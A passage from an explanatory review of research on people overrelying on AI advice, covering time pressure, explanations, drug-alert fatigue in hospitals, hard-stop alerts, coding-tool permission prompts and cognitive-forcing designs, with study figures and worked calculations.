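The researchers split participants into two equal groups by how often they had followed bad advice. Only the less reliant half achieved complementary performance, with or without timers. This is partly true by definition, since people who follow bad advice less often make fewer mistakes. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their reliance in the first half of the session and measured their accuracy in the second.

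Under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent among people who overrelied on the AI. Other participants did about as well on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first, and they were faster. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of the people who got a random mix of help, so each figure is based on a small group.

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to put this into practice. They first needed a quick way to identify people who overrely on AI, so they included puzzles with deliberately wrong advice. Two such probes, which took about six minutes to reach, were enough to classify 92 percent of 147 people correctly. This figure may be too high, because the researchers used the same part of the session to determine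 who was truly an overrelier. Easy puzzles made better probes, because even careful people tend to follow the AI on hard ones.

A second experiment with 526 people adapted the AI's help to whether each person overrelied on it. Overreliers saw advice first when the AI was certain and saw no advice when it was uncertain. Everyone else saw advice first in most cases. The comparison groups included people who always saw advice first.

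Overreliers who got personalised help scored 3 points above the AI's own accuracy, while those who always saw advice first scored 3 points below it. The less reliant half were no more accurate with personalised help and took longer, at 51 seconds per alien instead of 44. Across all participants, the improvement in accuracy was not significant.

The gain for overreliers also depended on an assumption that no real system could meet. The researchers defined the AI as uncertain whenever its advice was wrong and certain whenever it was right or second-best, so personalised help removed all the wrong advice for the people most likely to follow it. A real system would still show them some wrong advice marked as certain.

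The help people had seen earlier also mattered. In the first of these two experiments, everyone spent ten minutes with a random mix of help, and the less reliant half later followed about 22 percent of wrong advice, whatever help they then got. In the second, personalised help started after about six minutes, and similar people who got it followed 41 percent of wrong advice. The comparison was unplanned, but Swaroop and colleagues reasonably suspect that the shorter period with mixed help gave people too little time to learn to verify the advice.

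### Hotel reviews with a timer or a fine

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared AI advice with and without explanations. Their 302 participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do little better than chance. Each participant judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. One group saw only the verdict, one also saw highlighted words, and one also read a rationale from ChatGPT.

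Every participant worked through eight reviews under each of three pay schemes. In the basic scheme, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the penalty scheme, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed scheme, a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

In the basic scheme, rationales improved both relative AI reliance (switching to the AI's answer when it is right) and relative self-reliance (keeping one's own right answer when the AI is wrong). Agreeing with the AI more often could not have produced both improvements. This is surprising because ChatGPT could have written a rationale for either verdict on the same review. The table shows how pressure changed the two rates compared with the basic scheme.

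| Explanation | Penalty for mistakes | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI reliance about the same, self-reliance lower | AI reliance about the same, self-reliance lower |
| Highlighted words | AI reliance higher, self-reliance about the same | Both lower |
| Rationale | Both lower | Both lower |

Pressure cancelled the benefit of the rationales, while the penalty made highlighted words more useful. The time limit was the most harmful, and its effect was clearest for rationales, where both drops were significant.

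Haduong and Smith attribute the damage to rushing. Participants took about 20 seconds per review in the timed scheme, compared with 30 in the others, so on average they left a third of their time unused. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But agreeing with the AI more often can't fully explain the damage, because it would have led participants to switch to correct advice more often, and with highlights or rationales they did so less often. They seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

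The penalty, by contrast, slowed people down. They spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer on the AI's advice, as the cost-benefit account predicts when mistakes are penalized more heavily. But their accuracy barely changed, since extra time doesn't much help people who don't know what a fake review looks like.

The individual cells of the table may be unreliable because each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice under each pay scheme. In a statistical model of the whole experiment, pressure was associated with lower accuracy and lower self-reliance, but had no clear effect on AI reliance. Highlighted words reduced AI reliance in the basic scheme, whereas Schemmer and colleagues had found an increase with a very similar screen.

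### The answer that comes first

A deadline doesn't always make people follow the AI more. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to give their own answer from the time they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of items. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. When people had less time to consider the suggestion, they were usually less likely to follow it and tended to keep their first answer.

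This fits the experiments with aliens if people in a hurry stay with the first answer. Overreliance then rises when the AI's advice comes first, while people who answer first stay with their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe this as anchoring, and suggest that people who are short of time stop adjusting their first answer sooner. In the hotel experiment, where people also answered first, the time limit made those shown highlights or rationales less willing to switch to correct advice. They also gave up more of their own correct answers, which anchoring doesn't explain.

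Some evidence also comes from professionals. In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases wrong advice led them to overturn a correct evaluation. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it appeared to make them more serious. In a later article, Rosbach (2026) reports that pathologists' estimates moved towards the AI's figure, and more so under time pressure. These results concern AI support as a whole, on one task in one specialty.

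### How a deadline can turn an explanation into reassurance

If the emergency doctor can spare only 15 seconds from the X-ray and the patient to read the AI's 40-second paragraph, they will probably skim it. Skimming is enough to see that the software has given reasons that sound competent, but not to find out whether the shadow described in the last sentence is really on the X-ray. The doctor then trusts the diagnosis more but is no more likely to catch a mistake. In terms of the checking formula, the deadline makes checking harder and the skimmed paragraph raises the AI's believed accuracy, both of which discourage the doctor from checking.

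In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people with a more transparent display checked the automation less and decided faster. In the master's thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) found that a time limit made people less accurate and less confident, but more trusting of the AI's suggestions and more likely to follow them.

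The claim that hurried people skim explanations is the weak point, because none of these experiments recorded which parts people read when they were short of time. The hotel experiment fits a milder account at least as well, in which rushed readers get little out of a rationale but aren't much misled by it either.

### When an explanation saves time

Even under a deadline, an explanation can help if it replaces work that the user would otherwise have to do. A doctor with 15 seconds to spare can't study a whole X-ray again, but can look at one marked spot. The argument about deadlines applies to explanations that give the user more to read.

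The best evidence comes from the task of choosing between unmanned vehicles, where the fuller display did some of the operator's arithmetic. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision, without the bonuses and queues that other experiments used to add pressure. The shorter limit made people less accurate and raised their workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit. A display can therefore be useful under a deadline even if it doesn't reduce the effect of having less time. For example, if it added five points of accuracy at either limit, people would do better at both, but the difference in accuracy between the two limits would stay the same.

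Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* is less favourable to displays that only direct attention, because users still need time and effort to work out what they mean. It suggests that when speed is critical, a signal that recommends an action may work better, provided it is reliable. This concern about interpretation applies to many heat maps, but less to displays whose meaning is obvious at a glance.

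In Greinecker's experiment, 239 people looked for Waldo, a small figure hidden in a crowd, in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and an AI suggested whether he was there. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's confidence, highlighted parts of the picture, or both. Each person made half of their decisions under a time limit. Highlights made people faster and more likely to follow the AI, but they did not increase the number of correct answers.

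The extra adherence came mainly when the AI correctly reported that Waldo was there and when it wrongly reported that he wasn't. This is likely because a highlight can show where Waldo is but can't show that he is absent. When the AI finds him and marks the spot, users can confirm it at a glance, but when it misses him, they would have to search the whole crowd to find the mistake.

Explanations are therefore most likely to help under a deadline when they show the user the one place to check or do a calculation that the user can see is right. Long rationales are less likely to help, as are highlighted words that the user doesn't know how to interpret. Even a good highlight helps with only some of the AI's answers. If the emergency doctor's software reports a fracture, it can mark the break, but if it reports that nothing is broken, the doctor still has to look at every bone.

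## What happens when warnings come too often?

When warnings come too often, people dismiss most of them, including some that matter. Dismissing any one warning is often reasonable, because most are wrong or irrelevant to the case. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, where prescribing software interrupts doctors with drug alerts. These alerts usually come from fixed rules, not from the kind of AI that reads X-rays, but the doctor still has to decide whether to follow them.

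### From order to override

Suppose the emergency doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The antibiotic makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely, so the pair is on the software's list of dangerous interactions. The software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, finds the match and interrupts the doctor with a pop-up window. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning by keeping the order. Many systems ask for a reason for the override, such as "will monitor".

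Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and reported an override rate of 90 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 85 to 95). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported an average of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. Hospitals differ so much that neither average predicts the rate at a particular hospital well.

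Staff override most alerts of other kinds too. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 3.7 million interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, in the first half of 2023. Their analysis excluded drug interactions and allergies. Of about 1,500 different alerts, eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95 percent of the time and the rest about 75 percent of the time.

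Override rates also depend on how researchers count. Some count clicks in the pop-up window, while others check the patient's chart for changes, since a doctor may dismiss an alert and then lower the dose an hour later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that used both methods. In one, doctors accepted 18 percent of alerts according to their clicks and 47 percent according to the charts. On average, the acceptance rate was about twice as high when measured from charts as from clicks.

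### One alert in twelve

Even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts when real dangers are rare. Suppose a hospital's doctors place 100,000 drug orders, of which 1 percent are dangerous. The software flags 90 percent of the dangerous orders and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 900 true alerts (90 percent of 1,000) and 9,900 false ones (10 percent of 99,000), so only one alert in twelve is right. In general,

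share of alerts that are right = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of orders that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous orders that the software flags, and f the share of safe orders that it flags. The table shows what happens when one of these changes.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| Software flags every dangerous order | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
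| Software flags 1 percent of safe orders, not 10 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10 percent of orders are dangerous, not 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |

An alert is much more likely to be correct if the software flags fewer safe orders or is used only where dangerous orders are common. Catching more of the dangerous orders makes little difference.

In the original example, doctors with perfect judgement would override 9,900 of the 10,800 alerts, or 92 percent. Doctors who dismissed nine in ten alerts without reading them would have almost the same override rate but miss about 810 of the 900 dangers. An override rate of about 90 percent could therefore result from either excellent judgement or no judgement.

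*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. If a careful check took 30 seconds, the 10,800 alerts in the example would take 90 hours, or six minutes for each real danger. Six minutes is well spent if it prevents a serious bleed, but it is harder to justify if most of the "dangers" are mild side effects that the doctor already expects. Those six minutes are also split across a dozen interruptions, eleven of which flag no real danger.

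### Were the overrides appropriate?

Reviewers have to check patients' charts case by case to find out whether doctors override the right alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such checks. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 63 to 100 percent for allergy alerts and from 0 to 95 percent for drug interaction alerts.

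Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, so careless rating doesn't explain such a wide range. Some of it must come from differences between hospitals and their software, but reviewers in different studies also applied different standards. Among the studies Poly and colleagues list, one by Nanji and colleagues judged 12 percent of interaction overrides appropriate, while *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* by Slight and colleagues judged 68 percent appropriate. Both cover 2009 to 2011 and report that doctors overrode 60.2 percent of interaction alerts, so they probably drew on the same records. Slight and colleagues sampled from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, which should have lowered the share judged appropriate.

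According to a summary by the US government's patient safety network, doctors overrode nearly 96 percent of the more than 16,000 drug interaction alerts studied in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020). Reviewers considered 45.4 percent of those overrides appropriate. More worryingly, doctors overrode 87 percent of alerts for the highest-priority interactions, and reviewers considered only 0.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. The study found 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. The summary gives no rate for patients whose doctors followed the alert, so it is unclear how many of these events could have been prevented by following the alerts.

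Few studies track the consequences for patients. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review looked at clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, describes the effect on patients as unproven.

### Volume, repetition, irrelevance and workload

Doctors might override alerts because they get too many, have seen the same ones before or are busy, or because the alerts don't matter for the patient. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these causes. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who had received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines.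 The clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts. Because that rate could hardly fall further, the clearest results concern the reminders.

Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders would accept 14 percent with one more per visit and about 10 percent with two more.

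For a typical clinician, 31.8 percent of drug alerts and 26.2 percent of reminders were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10 percent lower chance that the clinician would accept a reminder.

General workload, measured by the number of patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference. The records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions during a visit, so clinicians may still respond less well when rushed.

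These findings are associations, not experimental results, and overload alone doesn't explain one of them. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, perhaps because their patients took more drugs or differed in some other way that the records didn't capture.

Repeated alerts may do harm mainly because they are irrelevant. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert the first time, they overrode its repeats 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent when they had first accepted it. A doctor who has already decided that a patient tolerates two drugs together learns nothing from a second alert about them. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand.

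Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitization, in which people stop responding to an alert because they have grown used to it. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccines, which many patients may have already received elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and other evidence supports it. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

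Doctors describe getting used to alerts. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One compared clearing alerts to a game of whack-a-mole. Some said that making a mistake had broken their habit of dismissing alerts, but the habit was likely to return. Others recognized familiar alerts by their title or colour and dismissed them without feeling tired. An observer who saw only the clicks could mistake this for fatigue.

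Alerts are often irrelevant because they are poorly designed. The most common alert at Mayo Clinic warned that nobody had verified the medicines a patient took before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff did not act on it in 99 percent of cases. Al Wahsh and colleagues learned from an expert panel that it fired when physicians opened the verification step before pharmacists had finished their part. Another alert, about suicidal thoughts, could fire because of an old depression diagnosis in the patient's record, regardless of why the patient was in hospital.

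Making alerts rarer is not enough if they remain unhelpful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, where prescribers wrote 4.2 million prescriptions in two years. The hospital's software raised 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, fewer than one per hundred prescriptions, and prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of those alerts.

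### What counts as alert fatigue

Researchers usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but few say how they would recognize it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used only the number of alerts.

Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test. Alert fatigue is present if the rate of appropriate responses falls significantly below an earlier baseline and stays there, after researchers have accounted for other influences on how people respond. Doctors would have alert fatigue by this test if they responded appropriately to 80 percent of alerts in January but only 60 percent from April onwards, with similar patients and staffing. Because the test requires a decline, it would not find alert fatigue at a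 hospital where doctors have always overridden 90 percent of alerts, even if those alerts were useless.

This distinction affects what a hospital should do. Ray and colleagues reason that doctors who are tired of alerts in general would override all types at a similar rate. But Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts, 60 percent of interaction alerts and 29 percent of alerts about duplicate drugs, so they were distinguishing between types. Reviewers judged few of the interaction overrides appropriate. For those alerts, explaining the danger more clearly might therefore work better than showing fewer alerts.

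The proposed test would be hard to use. Someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate, which only three of the 22 reviews reported, and Nanji's and Slight's results show how much that judgement can vary. The test also needs a baseline from before fatigue set in, which is hard to get from doctors who have been dismissing alerts for years. Ray and colleagues say their proposal still needs testing.

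### Fewer alerts, in better places

Removing useless alerts is an obvious remedy and saves time, but a lower override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people pay more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose there had been 100 alerts, of which pharmacists accepted 7. If the hospital removed 50 that everyone overrode, pharmacists would still accept 7 of the remaining 50, and the override rate would fall to 86 percent without any change in their behaviour.

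Measuring what patients receive is more informative. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, describes a trial with 9,887 patients in several intensive care units, where the software showed doctors only interactions that were highly relevant in intensive care. Patients received 12 to 14 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining ones. This filtering affects the last two rows of the table above by flagging fewer safe orders and concentrating on those where danger is more common.

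Severity tiers let a hospital save its most forceful alerts for the greatest dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, 96.9 percent of mandatory alerts led to an intercepted prescription, compared with 54.2 percent of warnings and 1.0 percent of reminders. Reminders made up 42 percent of these alerts but only 1.3 percent of the interceptions, so the hospital could probably drop most of them and still intercept nearly as many prescriptions. The tiers also covered different kinds of error, so these figures aren't evidence that sorting alerts into tiers makes doctors more attentive.

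Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs across 22 studies. Tiers, shortcuts for common corrections and a required reason for overriding did not appear to raise acceptance. Only tailoring alerts to people's roles seemed to help, for instance by sending an alert to a pharmacist, who then decides whether to raise it with the doctor. That finding rests on few cases, since only four of the studies sent alerts to pharmacists.

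Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert is a weak check because they can pick one without acting on it. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92 percent of interaction alerts, most commonly on the grounds that they would monitor the patient. In a study that Hussain and colleagues cite, reviewers found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of the cases where doctors had said they would do it.

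Software can also show an alert without interrupting the doctor, as a symbol on the screen or a list to open when convenient. Bittmann and colleagues (2024) tracked 11,428 such alerts and found that the problem later disappeared from the patient's record in 56.1 percent of all cases and in 80.9 percent of those involving drug interactions. These rates look far better than those for pop-ups, but some problems may have disappeared for reasons other than the alert, such as the end of a course of treatment.

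Alerts shown only on request can still be irrelevant. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a system in which doctors press a button to see alerts. Pharmacists found that the content of most alerts was correct, but many didn't matter for the particular patient. Such a system also relies on doctors to suspect a problem, or at least to make a habit of pressing the button.

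### A warning that doctors could not click away

A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes another step, usually calling the pharmacy. It resembles cognitive forcing in AI advice, but it requires the extra effort before people reject the software's advice rather than before they accept it. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors who wanted to override an alert had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger. They still overrode 65.3 percent of the alerts, which carelessness can't explain.

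*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, published in 2010, in which Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop. The alert concerned the emergency doctor's combination, warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the new alert or the usual practice, a warning phone call from a pharmacist. The alert stated that prescribing the two drugs together was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, clinicians had to call the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

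The alert changed clinicians' behavior. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and in 13.5 percent of the 148 comparable cases in the other group. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though a difference remained at the end.

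But the alert also kept some patients from getting treatment they needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin one day and three days late. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that these delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold such a promising alert from the control group.

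The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm. The four delays affected about one in thirteen of the 52 patients involved in alerts in the hard-stop group, which is a substantial share. But nobody counted how many bleeds the alert prevented, and not reordering a drug within ten minutes is a poor measure of whether the patient was better off. Strom and Schinnar also say the balance is unclear.

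Still, the delays show the harm a hard stop can do when an alert is wrong for the patient. A false alert in an ordinary pop-up wastes a few seconds. But if the software in the earlier example blocked every order it flagged, it would hold up 9,900 safe prescriptions to stop 900 dangerous ones. Hard stops therefore make sense only when the alerts are almost always right, or when a short delay does little harm and the pharmacy answers quickly.

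### Permission prompts in coding tools

AI coding tools create a similar problem when they ask a person to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these prompts, though most commands are probably safe. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

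## Can users be made to think before they accept, and at what price?

Some designs get people to accept less wrong advice by making them think first. These designs take extra time and often lead people to reject some right advice as well. Newer experiments suggest that a light interruption can work at least as well as a demanding one, and that demanding ones sometimes have no effect.

### From the clinic to the screen

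Cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people's decisions to make them think, comes from medicine. Doctors often get a diagnosis wrong because they jump to a conclusion or put the facts together badly, not because they lack knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these habits, or hospitals can interrupt them as they decide. The interruption may be a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a planned pause to reconsider), or a requirement to rule out an alternative first. An emergency doctor, for instance, would have to say why the patient doesn't have heart failure before writing "pneumonia". According to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), studies indicate that such interruptions improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

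AI software can interrupt its users in three main ways:

- Decide first: the doctor records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's and may switch. This keeps the AI's answer from becoming the starting point.
- Wait: the AI's diagnosis appears after a delay. By then the doctor has probably formed a view to compare it with.
- Ask: the diagnosis stays hidden until the doctor clicks a button. People sometimes resist advice they didn't request, and may pay more attention to advice they did.

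All three are easy to defeat. A doctor in a hurry can enter a careless first answer, look at something else during the delay, or click the button every time out of habit.

### Swapping the carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues tested all three designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient with few carbohydrates instead of the main source, so participants who studied the photograph had a chance to notice the error.

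Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation listing the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour for each replacement. One version also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The rest got the same suggestion and explanation through one of the forcing designs, with a 30-second delay in the waiting version. Each person tried two designs. Each design had twelve scored meals, and the advice was wrong for three of them.

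The table pools the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly from one another. Its percentages are for the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64 | 48 |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42 | 56 | 57 |

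Forcing users to think cut overreliance by 16 percentage points. But people without AI did far better on the same meals, so forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from the wrong advice. The results were weaker for the whole decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. Overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be chance, though correct answers to meals with wrong advice rose from 3 to 9 percent.

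Because every forcing design included the explanation, the experiment can't show whether forcing made people read the explanation more critically or just look harder at the meal. To find out, researchers would need to test forcing with and without an explanation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared text and visual explanations with four forcing designs in an experiment where 108 people made decisions about managing diabetes. Treating explanations and forcing as alternatives helps a designer choose between them, but doesn't show how they work together.

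*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision. If the machine diagnoses pneumonia and a doctor uses the delay to consider heart failure, the doctor gets reasons for pneumonia but no help evaluating heart failure.

### The cost in right advice

People caught many more errors with forcing, yet their overall accuracy barely changed. They must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that figure for the ingredient choice, but the accuracy formula gives an estimate. If F is the share of correct choices when the AI is right, then

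56 = 0.75 × F + 0.25 × 8 when people saw the advice at once

57 = 0.75 × F + 0.25 × 27 with forcing

This makes F about 72 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. Forcing gained 19 points on wrong advice and lost about 5 on right advice. The loss is a rough estimate because it depends on a small difference between two averages. It could be anywhere from zero to more than ten points.

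With these figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, forcing would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases and cause nearly five. It would then make sense only if accepting wrong advice were at least five times as bad as rejecting right advice. That could well be true when the mistake is a missed heart failure, but hardly when it concerns the contents of a bowl of rice. People might also behave differently with a more accurate AI, so the 79 percent threshold is only a guide.

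Cau and Spano raise a different worry about designs that ask users for a first answer. They note that, according to several studies, any gain in accuracy may come from users moving closer to the AI's answers, including its wrong ones, rather than from better thinking.

### Do people dislike being interrupted?

The carbohydrate experiment is well known for showing that people dislike the designs that help them most. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, for example, reports that participants disliked the interventions. The average ratings, on five-point scales, are milder than that:

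| Rating | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing differed significantly from advice shown immediately only in complexity. People found the task no harder with forcing, and they clearly preferred forcing to having no AI.

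The trade-off appears in correlations. People who made better choices when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less, like it less and find the task harder. But someone who notices that the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates has good reason to trust it less. The correlations would look much the same if catching errors worsened the ratings and the interruptions didn't bother anyone.

### Who benefits

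Need for Cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. The table shows percentages for meals with wrong advice.

| | High: advice at once | High: forcing | Low: advice at once | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77 | 57 | 50 | 37 |
| Right ingredient | 8 | 29 | 9 | 26 |
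| Right ingredient and replacement | 2 | 11 | 3 | 6 |

All three changes were significant among people who enjoy thinking. Among the others, only the improvement in choosing the right ingredient was.

This raises a fairness problem, because the people who gained more were already ahead. Across all the AI designs, those who enjoy thinking got 44 percent of whole decisions right, compared with 23 percent for the rest. A design that helps the stronger group more will widen the gap even if everyone improves. If doctors differ in the same way, a hospital that introduced forcing would do the least for patients whose doctors make the most mistakes.

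The evidence that one group benefits more is weaker than the argument for it. The two groups gained nearly the same amount on the ingredient, 21 and 17 points. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The gap is wider for the whole decision (9 points and 3), but few people in either group got those meals right. The less keen thinkers also had less overreliance to reduce, because they more often made a mistake of their own instead of accepting the AI's.

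Other studies disagree about how much the trait matters. Cau and Spano had 288 participants judge loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy or workload between people high and low in the trait. Their result is a reason to doubt that the trait matters in general, but it provides little evidence about who benefits from being interrupted, because they didn't use forcing.

People who enjoy thinking gained more from forcing, but they trusted the AI less with it than with advice shown immediately (3.56 compared with 3.89) and were less willing to use it frequently (3.44 compared with 3.75). Ratings from people who enjoy thinking less did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter forcing for this second group, who may need it more and seem to object less. Swaroop and colleagues later tried to tailor help to each user under time pressure,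 with mixed results.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them an incomplete explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI gave everyone a suggested solution, with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

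Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. People high in Need for Cognition again benefited more, this time from explanations in general.

This result fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues better than the view that explanations mainly persuade and that less explanation is therefore safer, because these explanations made the answer easier to check. People can check a path by adding up lengths, and a correction by rereading the sentence. A full explanation can do some of that work for them, and removing half of it leaves them to do the work themselves. The same reasoning does not support giving a full rationale for a chest X-ray, which the doctor may be unable to check however complete it is.

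### One sentence or a written reply

Chatbots give users more to check than a single suggestion, so forcing could help more there, or wear people out sooner. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three interventions among 400 people, who answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The groups differed in how the advice looked:

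- Plain advice, with an answer and an argument for it.
- The same advice with a fixed sentence reminding people to verify it.
- The same advice with uncertain words highlighted.
- An "implicit answer", which gave the argument but left people to work out which answer it supported. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

The table covers the LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer, in percent.

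| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 44 |
| With reminder | 71 | 56 |
| With highlighting | 52 | 62 |
| Implicit answer | 58 | 63 |

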